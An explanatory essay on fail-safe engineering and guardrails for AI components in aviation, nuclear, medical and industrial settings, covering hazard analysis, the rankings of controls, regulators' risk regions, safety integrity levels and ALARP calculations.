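# Guardrails and fail-safe design for AI in regulated industries

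## Failing safely, and why AI components make it harder

Fail-safe design means designing a machine or process so that, when part of it breaks, it ends up in a state that does little or no harm. Aviation, railways, nuclear power and medicine have long relied on it. Companies in these industries now want to use AI components, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from a written specification. These components make mistakes that nobody can fully predict or remove by testing, so engineers and regulators have to ask how much harm a mistake can do and what limits that harm.

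### A brake that applies itself

In the simplest kind of air brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe and the pressure pushes the brake shoes onto the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the train has no brakes. George Westinghouse reversed this arrangement in the nineteenth century. In his system, each car carries its own tank of compressed air and a control valve. The locomotive keeps the pipe along the train at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi), which holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve on each car lets air from the car's tank into the brake cylinder and the brakes go on. A burst hose therefore stops the train, and so does a broken coupling that pulls the hoses apart.

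This is fail-safe because losing the control signal has the same effect as an order to stop, and every car carries the energy it needs to stop, so stopping doesn't depend on the part that failed. It also helps that a train stopped with its brakes on is harmless almost anywhere.

But the brake is fail-safe only against certain failures. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer released the automatic brakes and left the train held by seven hand brakes and the locomotives' separate brakes, which need air pressure to stay on. Firefighters later shut down the only running locomotive to put out a fire. Its compressor stopped, and the air leaked away at about 1 psi a minute. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. The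 hand brakes supplied about 48,600. When the pressure in the locomotive brakes had fallen to 27 psi, those brakes supplied about 97,400, leaving the total a few hundred pounds short. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

The pressure in the main pipe was falling all this time, which should have applied the automatic brakes on every car, but it fell too slowly for the valves to respond. In a TSB test on a single car, the pressure fell to 10 psi over 75 minutes and the brakes never engaged. So a system is fail-safe only against a list of failures that somebody has to write, and writing that list is much of the difficulty with an AI component.

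### Hazards, safe states and reliability

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings, such as the oil train on the slope with its brakes weakening. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and stay in, where the hazard cannot cause harm. The car industry's definition is a little looser. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated vehicles, follows the standard ISO 26262 in defining it as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". For a self-driving car this usually means stopping. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. Stopping does not always remove the risk, since a car that has stopped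 in the fast lane of a motorway is still in some danger.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to assume that any single element may fail during any one flight, however improbable that is. The aircraft must still be able to fly on and land. The FAA confusingly calls this its "fail-safe design concept".

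Some systems have no single safe state. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency.

Leveson's larger point there is that safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. The Mars Polar Lander was made of reliable parts and crashed without any of them failing. Its legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software was required to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut off the engines too early. Conversely, a train whose valves are so sensitive that it brakes to a halt at every small leak would be very unreliable,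 but would rarely harm its passengers.

The car industry's standards make this distinction. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) counts hazards from inadequate specification or performance alongside those from something breaking.

Under Leveson's definition of reliability, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements, so nothing an AI component does counts as a failure if nobody has written requirements for it. Hazards are easier to define because they lie in the system's surroundings. An engineer can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian without first defining an image classifier's correct output for every possible image.

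### Four states and eight steps

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains how engineers of critical systems think about failure. It describes a system as being in one of four states: working normally, in error, failed into a safe or minimum-loss state, or having caused a loss. Designers can try to make errors rarer. They can also design the system to return from error to normal operation without interrupting service (fail-operational design), or to move from error to a safe state and recover from there (fail-safe design). They can also plan for the aftermath of a loss.

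Better training only makes an AI model's errors rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined went little further. These frameworks relied on trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

They also break the traditional engineering process into eight steps, using aircraft flight control as the main example.

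| Step | What engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world the system will work in: the aircraft, the weather, the people, the sensors and how often they fail |
| 2. System requirements | State what effect the system should have, such as holding altitude within a range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose dropping without a command |
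| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including those that new safeguards introduce |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build it, and show that it satisfies the safety requirements, by analysis beforehand or by monitoring in use |
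| 8. Assurance case | Argue, with evidence, that all of this is enough (also called a safety case) |

The process is iterative. A fire suppression system removes one hazard but adds another, its own possible failure, so the engineers go back to step 5.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification (step 7). They trace all of them to failures in requirements validation (step 5), often combined with failures in earlier steps. Their example is MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down. Two aircraft crashed because its designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. Leveson similarly writes in a *Communications of the ACM* column that in hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, the software did what its flawed requirements specified. These are expert judgements, not published counts,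 but the experts otherwise approach the subject quite differently.

Machine learning first causes problems at steps 6 and 7, the part of the process that aviation has come closest to mastering. The difficult, accident-prone work on hazards and requirements remains as hard as before, and it is even harder for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products. Their developers do not know where the models will be used, so they can hardly carry out steps 1 to 5 and must leave them to whoever builds the application.

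### What a learned component breaks

Traditional assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three checks. The specification must meet the requirements, the finished system must meet the specification, and anything in the system that does not derive from the requirements must be harmless. A neural network may contain billions of numerical weights set by training, and an engineer cannot trace any of them to a requirement, so in effect the whole network falls under the third check.

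The most detailed account of this problem is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It starts from the lack of a full specification. Developers usually have only a broad requirement, such as "identify humans in an image", and a set of training examples to fill in the rest. Adelard points out that this is not an oversight, because if someone could write down the right output for every input, a conventional program could probably do the job. But without a full specification, nobody can list all the ways the component might fail, and fail-safe design begins with that list.

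Engineers also cannot trace a trained model's behaviour back to design intent. In ordinary software, a reviewer can follow a requirement into the design and the code, find a fault and remove it. A trained model's failures are also systematic in principle, since an input that makes a fixed model fail will usually make it fail the same way again. But in practice nobody can say which inputs those are, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. Engineers have good methods for parts that fail at random, but many of these methods trace a component's failure through to its effect on the system, which requires knowing how the component fails.

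An AI component can also be what Adelard calls a "poorly behaved function" of its inputs, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. If a temperature alarm sounds correctly at 90 degrees and at 100, an engineer who has read its few lines of code can be confident that it will sound at 95. But a trained image classifier may get two nearly identical pictures right and a third, in between them, wrong. Tests of such a component show little about the cases between the tests, and there are far too many possible images to test them all. In a control system, the same instability can make the output swing even when the input is steady except for a little noise.

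AI components are also harder to update safely. After fixing a bug in conventional software, a team can usually show which parts the change affects and retest only those. Correcting an AI component means changing its data, model or training, which alters its behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle correctly. Each fix is likely to introduce new errors, so the team has to repeat all the tests.

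More testing does not solve the problem where the stakes are very high. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, a rate Bloomfield and Rushby put at about one in a billion hours. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a component's failure rate and assumes that rate is constant. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *s* hours without one is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). A test without failures therefore gives only a 50% chance of getting through the same length of time again. Reaching that chance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

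Aircraft software is an exception to this arithmetic because engineers have other grounds for confidence in it. If they have strong reason to think that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* failure-free hours can support a forecast of about 10*n* more. They can also begin by seeking assurance only for a small fleet's first year, which might require 10,000 hours of testing to cover 100,000 hours of operation, and then build on experience. A learned component may not qualify for that tenfold gain, because the prior confidence comes from understanding how the component works. This matters little when the target is modest, such as one dangerous error in a few thousand hours, because testing can show directly that the component meets it, provided that conditions in use match those in the test.

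### Accepting errors and limiting what they cause

Engineers who cannot verify a component can still decide how much the system will depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective, in which engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler parts they can verify. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself, and they expect real systems to mix the two.

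A system may be acceptable even if its AI makes errors, as long as the possible consequences are known, limited and tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends partly on social attitudes. For example, people put up with deaths on the road that they would not accept from airlines or railways.

Adelard describes the simplest case, in which safety does not depend on determining whether the AI is right. For example, an AI might adjust a plant's control settings within a fixed range, where engineers have already shown that every combination of settings is safe. Alternatively, a physical stop might prevent a valve from opening beyond a certain flow, whatever the AI commands.

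Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. Limits can make an AI's errors tolerable, but they are not a reason to install it. British operators must also reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). To meet it, they would have to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional component would.

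For the claim to hold in a particular case, three things have to be in place:

- a limit that someone can state;
- a way to enforce it;
- somewhere safe to go when the system reaches it.

The train brake has a measurable limit (pressure), a mechanism to enforce it (the valve) and a safe state (standstill). AI applications often lack at least one of these. A valve's maximum opening is a number, but nobody can specify as precisely the point at which advice to a nurse becomes misleading. The enforcement mechanism can itself depend on AI. A guard that keeps a self-driving car clear of other vehicles has to detect them first, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is difficult without machine learning. An aircraft over the ocean has a limit and perhaps a guard to enforce it, but it has no safe place to stop.

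Adelard is most doubtful about fully autonomous systems that plan long sequences of actions. Probably nobody can list all the possible sequences or identify the safe ones, so a monitor could react only after the system had entered an unsafe state. Until methods improve, Adelard expects such systems to be confined to work that doesn't affect safety, or to settings that physically limit what they can do, such as an enclosed space for a robot.

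## What an AI guardrail is, and which kinds are strongest

People who build or regulate AI often use the word "guardrails" for very different kinds of limits. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, mean filters that block certain outputs, such as those containing forbidden words. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies the term more broadly, to "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries". American senators who call for guardrails usually want a law.

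A guardrail is most usefully defined as any technical control that limits the consequences of an AI component's errors. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent to compare quotes and draft purchase orders, and wants it to buy only from approved suppliers. The company can train the model to prefer those suppliers, which makes a bad order less likely. It can also write a policy telling staff what it wants. A law might make the company liable for a bad order or require it to manage the risk. But none of these stops a bad order from being sent. A guardrail could be software between the agent and the ordering system that rejects any order to a supplier not on the approved list, even when the model is wrong and nobody is thinking about the policy.

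Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance standard while its agent runs without any meaningful check of this kind. Not every policy can become a guardrail. In the same example, the company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair. Software can't check an order for fairness the way it checks a supplier's number, so Koch leaves that requirement to careful design, audits and human review.

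*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also distinguishes training from guardrails, contrasting attempts to build human values into an AI with mechanisms that check its outputs before they affect the world. Instructions in a prompt belong with training, although many companies call them guardrails. *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), by staff of the digital agency dxw, describes a stern instruction in capital letters as only "asking the AI to behave".

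### Two objections to the word

The University of York white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024), by John McDermid and colleagues, argues that the metaphor is misleading. A driver on a mountain road can see the edge, but often nobody can see where an AI's behaviour becomes dangerous. Highway engineers test their barriers by crashing vehicles of known weight and speed into them, but few people have measured how strong an AI guardrail is. An AI guardrail also works only if people use it properly. For example, a filter tuned for adult patients may do little for children.

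Some of dxw's staff defended the word because real guardrails are imperfect too. People climb over balcony rails, and motorway barriers corrode. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfection, but it doesn't answer the York objection about measurement, which concerns how much confidence a guardrail deserves before someone has located the edge and tested the rail. The objection doesn't show that AI guardrails fail, and it is weak where the edge is a number, such as a valve's maximum opening.

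Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use "guardrails" differently, to mean fixed legal rules that ban a use of AI or prescribe how developers must build it. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to write such rules well. For example, if a rule bans race as an input to a model, the model may still learn to discriminate using postal codes, and the ban could keep developers from noticing.

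An alternative proposal is for regulators to require each firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, keep the plan up to date and let auditors inspect it. Its proponents compare this to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom but protects people only if someone holds the other end. Similar rules have reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, though this evidence comes from industries other than AI.

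This argument is about how to write laws, and it doesn't rule out technical guardrails. Coglianese and Crum expect firms on a leash to install guardrails, and they accept that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same standard test as any other brake. So their case is strong for general-purpose models and much weaker for a narrow component inside a machine that regulators already understand. They also admit that firms may produce the required plans "in the most pro forma manner" unless someone checks. It is harder for an inspector to check a company's diligence than to test a limit on a valve.

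### Controls outside and inside the model

McDermid and colleagues divide controls into extrinsic and intrinsic. An extrinsic control acts on behaviour measurable from outside the model, such as a speed, a dose or a command to a database. An intrinsic control changes the model itself or how it reaches its answers. Engineers can often build an extrinsic control from conventional parts and verify it by conventional methods without understanding the model, but they need something to measure.

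*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper shows mathematically that, if a language model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition because a program can scan for them.

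No guard can always tell whether a program would delete a database just by reading its code. Suppose someone takes an arbitrary program that leaves the database alone and adds a command at the end to delete it. The new program deletes the database only if the original finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. A monitor that intercepts each command while the program runs avoids the problem, since it only has to block the delete command when it arrives. It blocks every deletion and nothing else, provided that it observes every command and can stop each one.

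The theorem rules out a perfect guard but doesn't show how often a guard errs in practice. It also doesn't apply to a model with a fixed maximum output length, for which an exact guard always exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Still, the theorem is a good reason to limit an AI's actions, where possible, rather than the meaning of its text.

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) compare controls at every stage from training to the final action. They find that these controls tend to offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement over a narrow area. For instance, software can restrict a language model's choice of each next word so that its output always fits a required form, but a correctly formatted prescription can still name the wrong drug.

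### York's five levels

The York white paper ranks controls in five levels, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extrinsic | Stall protection for a drone |
| 2 | Extrinsic | Trigger words in a medical triage chatbot |
| 3 | Human | A second reader in pathology |
| 4 | Intrinsic | A sepsis model retrained to avoid sudden changes of dose |
| 5 | Intrinsic | Retrieval of documents for a language model |

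A winged drone stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. If an AI is flying the drone, conventional software can compare that angle with a fixed limit and override any command that would exceed it, whatever the AI's reason for the command. Engineers know the limit from aerodynamics and can test the software with ordinary methods. This is about as strong as a guardrail can be, but it still depends on its sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software also acted on the angle of the wing, and a single faulty sensor was enough to trigger it wrongly.

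A triage chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and advises them where to seek help. Conventional software can scan the conversation for phrases such as "chest pain" and send the patient straight to emergency care, whatever the chatbot was about to recommend. Even a flawless scan can miss an emergency, because the phrases are only a rough stand-in for the hazard, whereas the drone's limit is very close to the hazard itself. For example, a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest may be having a heart attack without using any phrase on the list.

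In pathology, a person and an AI can each examine the same tissue sample, and if they disagree, someone looks again. This can catch errors that nobody could define as a measurable limit on the AI's output, because the pathologist judges the sample itself. But it works only to the extent that the pathologist and the AI make different mistakes, and a pathologist who sees the AI's answer first may simply agree with it.

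Doctors often treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They normally change the dose gradually, since a sudden change can make the blood pressure collapse or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a model on hospital records to recommend doses, then compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 2,160 other patients. Clinicians had made the largest possible jump from one step to the next, between no vasopressor and a typical dose in the highest band (0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute), for 2.6% of patients, while the model recommended such a jump for 35%.

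Jia and colleagues then gave the model information it had lacked about how the dose had changed since the previous step, and added a penalty during training for jumps of this size. The share of patients affected fell to 7.87%, which is a large improvement but still three times the clinicians' rate. Strictly speaking, the retraining is not a guardrail, because it makes these jumps rarer without blocking them or limiting their effects when they occur.

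Retrieval is weaker still. Software searches a trusted collection, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the language model's prompt. This tends to reduce fabrication, but the search may return the wrong passages, and the model can misread or ignore the ones it gets. Retrieval also doesn't target a particular dangerous behaviour, as the sepsis penalty does.

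A control's level depends partly on the engineer's choices, so the sepsis case could move up the ranking. Because a change of dose is a number, a few lines of conventional code could block the largest changes. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) tested this combination of model and code on a benchmark of sepsis cases, with four constraints drawn from clinical guidelines. A model trained to follow the constraints still violated them 22.88% of the time. When a filter checked each action against the guidelines before it took effect, violations fell to 0.41%.

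These percentages are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who counted patients and tested for a different hazard. Within this one experiment, the extrinsic filter removed nearly all of the violations that remained after training, and it changed about 21% of the model's decisions to do so. A filter that changes this many decisions determines a good part of the treatment, so a hospital would need evidence about how patients fare under the model and filter together, not just under the model.

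### Should people rank above retraining?

The most debatable part of the ranking is that it places human control above intrinsic control, because human supervisors can be nearly useless. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's AI had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not classify her. The driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone.

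Retrained models can make fewer dangerous decisions than clinicians. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous decisions in treating sepsis, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They searched 984,269 points in patients' records for these decisions and found that clinicians had made one at about 2.2% of the points. An existing sepsis model, the AI Clinician, chose one slightly less often, and retraining it with penalties for these decisions lowered its rate to 1.9%.

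This result gives at most indirect support for ranking intrinsic control above human control. Festor and colleagues measured how often doctors prescribe something dangerous, but human control depends on a separate skill, which is catching a dangerous recommendation when reviewing an AI's output. Some of the clinicians' apparent errors may also have been sound decisions. For example, high blood pressure can be the right target for a patient with a brain injury, and the records do not always show such reasons. The study by Jia and colleagues favors the clinicians, who made far fewer sudden jumps than even the retrained model.

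A better argument for York's order is that a penalty in training discourages only the errors somebody thought to penalise, and the same model still makes the decisions. A doctor at the bedside has information the model lacks and can reject a recommendation that is wrong in a way nobody foresaw. This helps only if the doctor has enough time and information to judge the case, and the authority to overrule the model. A pathologist with an afternoon to study a slide may well have all three. Someone supervising a fast drone does not have the time, so a well-trained model is probably a better safeguard there than a person with an override button.

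York's order is therefore a sensible default for slow decisions that an expert can check, but a poor one for fast or monotonous work. According to a University of York article on human control of AI, the effectiveness and reliability of human controls need assurance, just as the technical parts do. Until someone has measured how many errors the supervisors catch, their presence is weak evidence of safety. Developers seldom have to choose between human review and changes to the model. A doctor can still review the sepsis model's doses after it is retrained, and will have fewer bad ones to catch.

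### Removing the hazard, and adding layers

York's levels resemble a much older ranking from workplace safety. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures, and protective equipment. Physical guardrails rank in the middle. The OSHA Education Center's *The Hierarchy of Hazard Controls* gives a construction example that lists them as engineering controls, below assembling parts on the ground so that fewer people work at height.

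The higher options have equivalents in AI, though they are easy to overlook when the discussion is about guardrails. A company can use a conventional program instead of AI for the most dangerous part of a task, or withhold abilities that the AI does not need. Koch's purchasing agent is much easier to control if it has limited credentials and access only to purchasing tools. If it cannot reach the payroll system, for example, it needs no filter to stop it from changing salaries.

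When a hazard remains, one control is rarely enough. WorkSafeBC, the workplace safety agency of British Columbia, advises employers to consider every type of control, because controls often work best in combination. Firefighters, for example, can't eliminate the danger by staying out of a burning building, so they combine equipment, procedures and protective clothing.

Chemical plants apply the same idea under the name "layers of protection". A reactor may have a control system that keeps its temperature steady, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Each layer is there in case the ones before it fail. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons, so a second AI model that checks the first adds little if both learned the same mistakes from the same data.

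Layered guardrails should include at least one barrier against each serious failure mode, meaning each distinct way the system could fail and cause serious harm. Suppose a triage chatbot could overlook a heart attack, invent a drug dose or reveal another patient's records. Trigger words guard against overlooking the heart attack. Ten more lists of emergency phrases might strengthen that barrier, but they wouldn't prevent an invented dose. The hospital could guard against invented doses by holding any message that contains a dose until a nurse approves it. It could protect other patients' records by giving the chatbot access only to the current patient's.

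Matching barriers to failures reveals gaps that counting layers would miss. Burt and colleagues, whose company has a commercial interest in the subject, warn that ordinary output filters miss plausible but inaccurate medical advice, leaks of confidential information and discrimination, because none of these has to contain a forbidden word. A system with several such filters would still have no barrier against any of the three.

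The rule is hard to apply to AI components because nobody can list all the ways they fail. Engineers can partly get around this by placing a barrier close to the harm. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise, and stall protection overrides a dangerous command whatever produced it. One such barrier covers many failure modes, including some that nobody has thought of. It is harder to find one for a chatbot because the harm from its bad advice happens later, for example when a patient at home decides not to call an ambulance.

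## Matching safeguards to uncertainty and consequence

Safeguards cost money and take time, and most also make the AI less useful. An organisation therefore can't apply the strongest available control to every use, and has to decide how much protection each one needs. This depends on how much harm a failure could do and how well people can predict when the AI will fail.

### Can somebody check the output in time?

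In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (the CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI uses into four regions, based on how badly a failure could affect safety or security and how much autonomy the AI has. Autonomy ranges from helping a person decide to acting with little or no supervision.

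| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts largely by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3, such as helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1, where operators may have the most freedom | Region 2, where people may have less time to step in |

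In region 3, someone can verify an output before anyone acts on it. The danger is an error that nobody notices, so the regulators ask for a robust verification process. In region 4, a person might be able to verify the output, but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to be right or a more robust component has to limit the damage when it is wrong.

Whether a high-consequence use belongs in region 3 or region 4 therefore depends on whether somebody can check the output in time, which designers can partly control. For example, if an AI proposes tomorrow's insulin doses and a pharmacist reviews them overnight, the use belongs in region 3. If the same model adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes, no pharmacist can keep up, and the use belongs in region 4.

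The person checking an AI's output needs both enough time and a way to tell whether the output is right. Adelard notes that when an AI performs a task that neither people nor conventional software can do, they may also be unable to tell whether the result is correct.

The scheme provides an initial sort but does not measure risk. The CNSC, ONR and NRC make no claim about how to quantify the risk, and their paper is not formal guidance. The scheme also has no scale for uncertainty, so a model with ten years of good records could fall in the same region as a new one.

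### A low-risk use that strains a safety system

The regulators' own example shows how easily someone could put a use in the wrong region. A nuclear plant uses AI to analyse maintenance data from its turbines and find maintenance it can drop. A failure could affect nuclear safety, which is easy to miss because the turbines generate electricity and the AI doesn't control the reactor. With less maintenance, a turbine may have more unnecessary shutdowns (or "trips"). These can lead to reactor trips, each of which calls on the reactor's safety systems.

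Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reactor's protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. If the reactor trips once every two years, the plant can expect a trip with failed protection about once in 20,000 years. If poor maintenance raises the rate to two trips a year, that becomes once in 5,000 years, so the risk quadruples even though the protection system hasn't changed.

A reviewer had plenty of time to check the AI's advice in this case, but one who looked only at the turbine might still have approved it, because the harm appears in a different part of the plant. To place a use correctly, engineers have to follow its effects through the whole plant, including what people do with the AI's advice. The regulators suggest asking whether the tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means.

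### Tolerating, preventing or outweighing the harm

Once engineers know what a failure could do, they need an argument for accepting the AI anyway. Adelard identifies three claims that a company might make:

- The system can tolerate the failure, because a wrong output would not cause a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or human supervisors prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces more significant risks.

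Tolerance is the most secure of these where it is available, as with the valve and its physical stop, but companies can claim it too readily. Even an AI that only analyses a plant's logs can affect safety, because an operator may act on its diagnosis. Adelard therefore wants a careful demonstration that the AI is independent of the safety functions, and the turbine case shows what that demonstration has to cover.

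Most systems need prevention, because a wrong output could plausibly cause harm. Designers can sometimes help by choosing which way the AI errs. For example, they can tune a facial recognition system to keep a door locked when a match is uncertain. Wrongly keeping the door locked is a safe error at the entrance to a reactor building, but probably not at a fire exit.

The claim that AI removes larger risks than it introduces is the most tempting and needs the most evidence. The CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a plausible case in which AI takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the container may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

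The comparison has to include recovery from failures. If a robot gets stuck in a radioactive room, the worker who retrieves it might be exposed to more radiation than the original task would have involved. Adelard also doubts that a marginal improvement on some inputs will justify an AI that introduces significant new hazards or whose possible failures nobody can fully list.

One system may rely on different claims for different hazards. A company could tolerate small errors in a robot's position, use a barrier to keep the robot away from people, and accept the remaining risk of damage because the robot replaces more dangerous work.

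### How rarely a system must fail, and how sure anyone must be

A target such as "no more than one failure in 1,000 demands" sets a safeguard's maximum failure rate. People often confuse this rate with how confident they should be that the safeguard meets the target.

Suppose a company tests a filter on 100 dangerous outputs and the filter catches them all. A filter that misses 3% of dangerous outputs would still pass this test about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent, realistic cases without a miss. For 99% confidence, it would need about 4,600.

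Doubt about a safety analysis can matter more than the failure rate it produces. For example, engineers might calculate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a safeguard but see a 1% chance that they have made a basic mistake, such as testing it on the wrong kind of patient. In the worst case, that mistake would mean the safeguard always fails, so the overall chance of failure on the next demand would be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. Cutting the calculated failure rate tenfold would hardly change that figure, but halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it. With AI components, doubt is often the larger part of the overall risk because nobody has a full specification to check them against.

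Industrial safety engineers express the required failure rate as a safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels for safety functions, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. If a function acts only occasionally, its level depends on its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in dangerous events |
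|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The standard calls for more rigorous design, review and testing at higher integrity levels to increase confidence in a component. These methods depend on engineers being able to understand the component. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for AI components to be as reliable as conventional software, so the conventional safeguards around them will usually have to meet the high integrity levels instead.

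Aviation designers assess a failure's severity separately from its probability. They first work out the worst effect the failure could have on the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one rarer than one in 10 million and a major one rarer than one in 100,000. Severity also determines the development assurance level, from A for catastrophic effects to E for no safety effect.

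The assurance level determines how much evidence a software developer must produce. The industry's guidance, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. It also states that developing software to a given level does not establish a failure rate for it. Level A therefore describes the care and evidence behind the software, and a company cannot cite it as proof of a rate such as one failure in a billion hours.

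This doesn't transfer easily to AI, as one of the level A objectives shows. Testers must exercise each condition that affects a decision in the code. Most of a neural network's behaviour comes from its numerical weights, so a few tests can run all of the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

### When is the risk low enough?

Under the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, engineers may have to reduce risk further than a failure target requires. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, as intolerable. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would grossly outweigh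 its benefit.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent one death every 100 years, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then worth £20,000 a year. If the safeguard costs £30,000 a year, the company should probably still install it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £2 million a year, the company would have a good case for refusing.

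Even if an AI makes a plant safer overall by removing larger risks than it introduces, the operator should still add an inexpensive limit on its outputs if that would make the plant safer still.

### Working out the protection for a dosing adviser

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI makes 10,000 drug dose recommendations a year. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the hospital can expect 10 dangerous recommendations a year.

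If such an error could kill, the hospital might set a target of 0.00001 harmful errors a year, or one in 100,000 years. It would then need to reduce harmful errors by a factor of 10 ÷ 0.00001, or one million. That is ten times the maximum reduction for SIL 4, so no single safeguard on the integrity scale would be enough.

Now suppose that conventional software caps every dose at a level where an error can do only minor harm. The hospital might then tolerate 0.01 harmful errors a year, or one every 100 years. The necessary reduction is a factor of 10 ÷ 0.01, or 1,000. This factor is at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Achieving it is demanding but possible with conventional engineering.

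| | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations a year | 10 | 10 |
| Worst likely harm | Death | Minor harm |
| Tolerable harmful errors a year | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Necessary reduction | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Error-free test cases for 95% confidence | About 3 million | About 3,000 |

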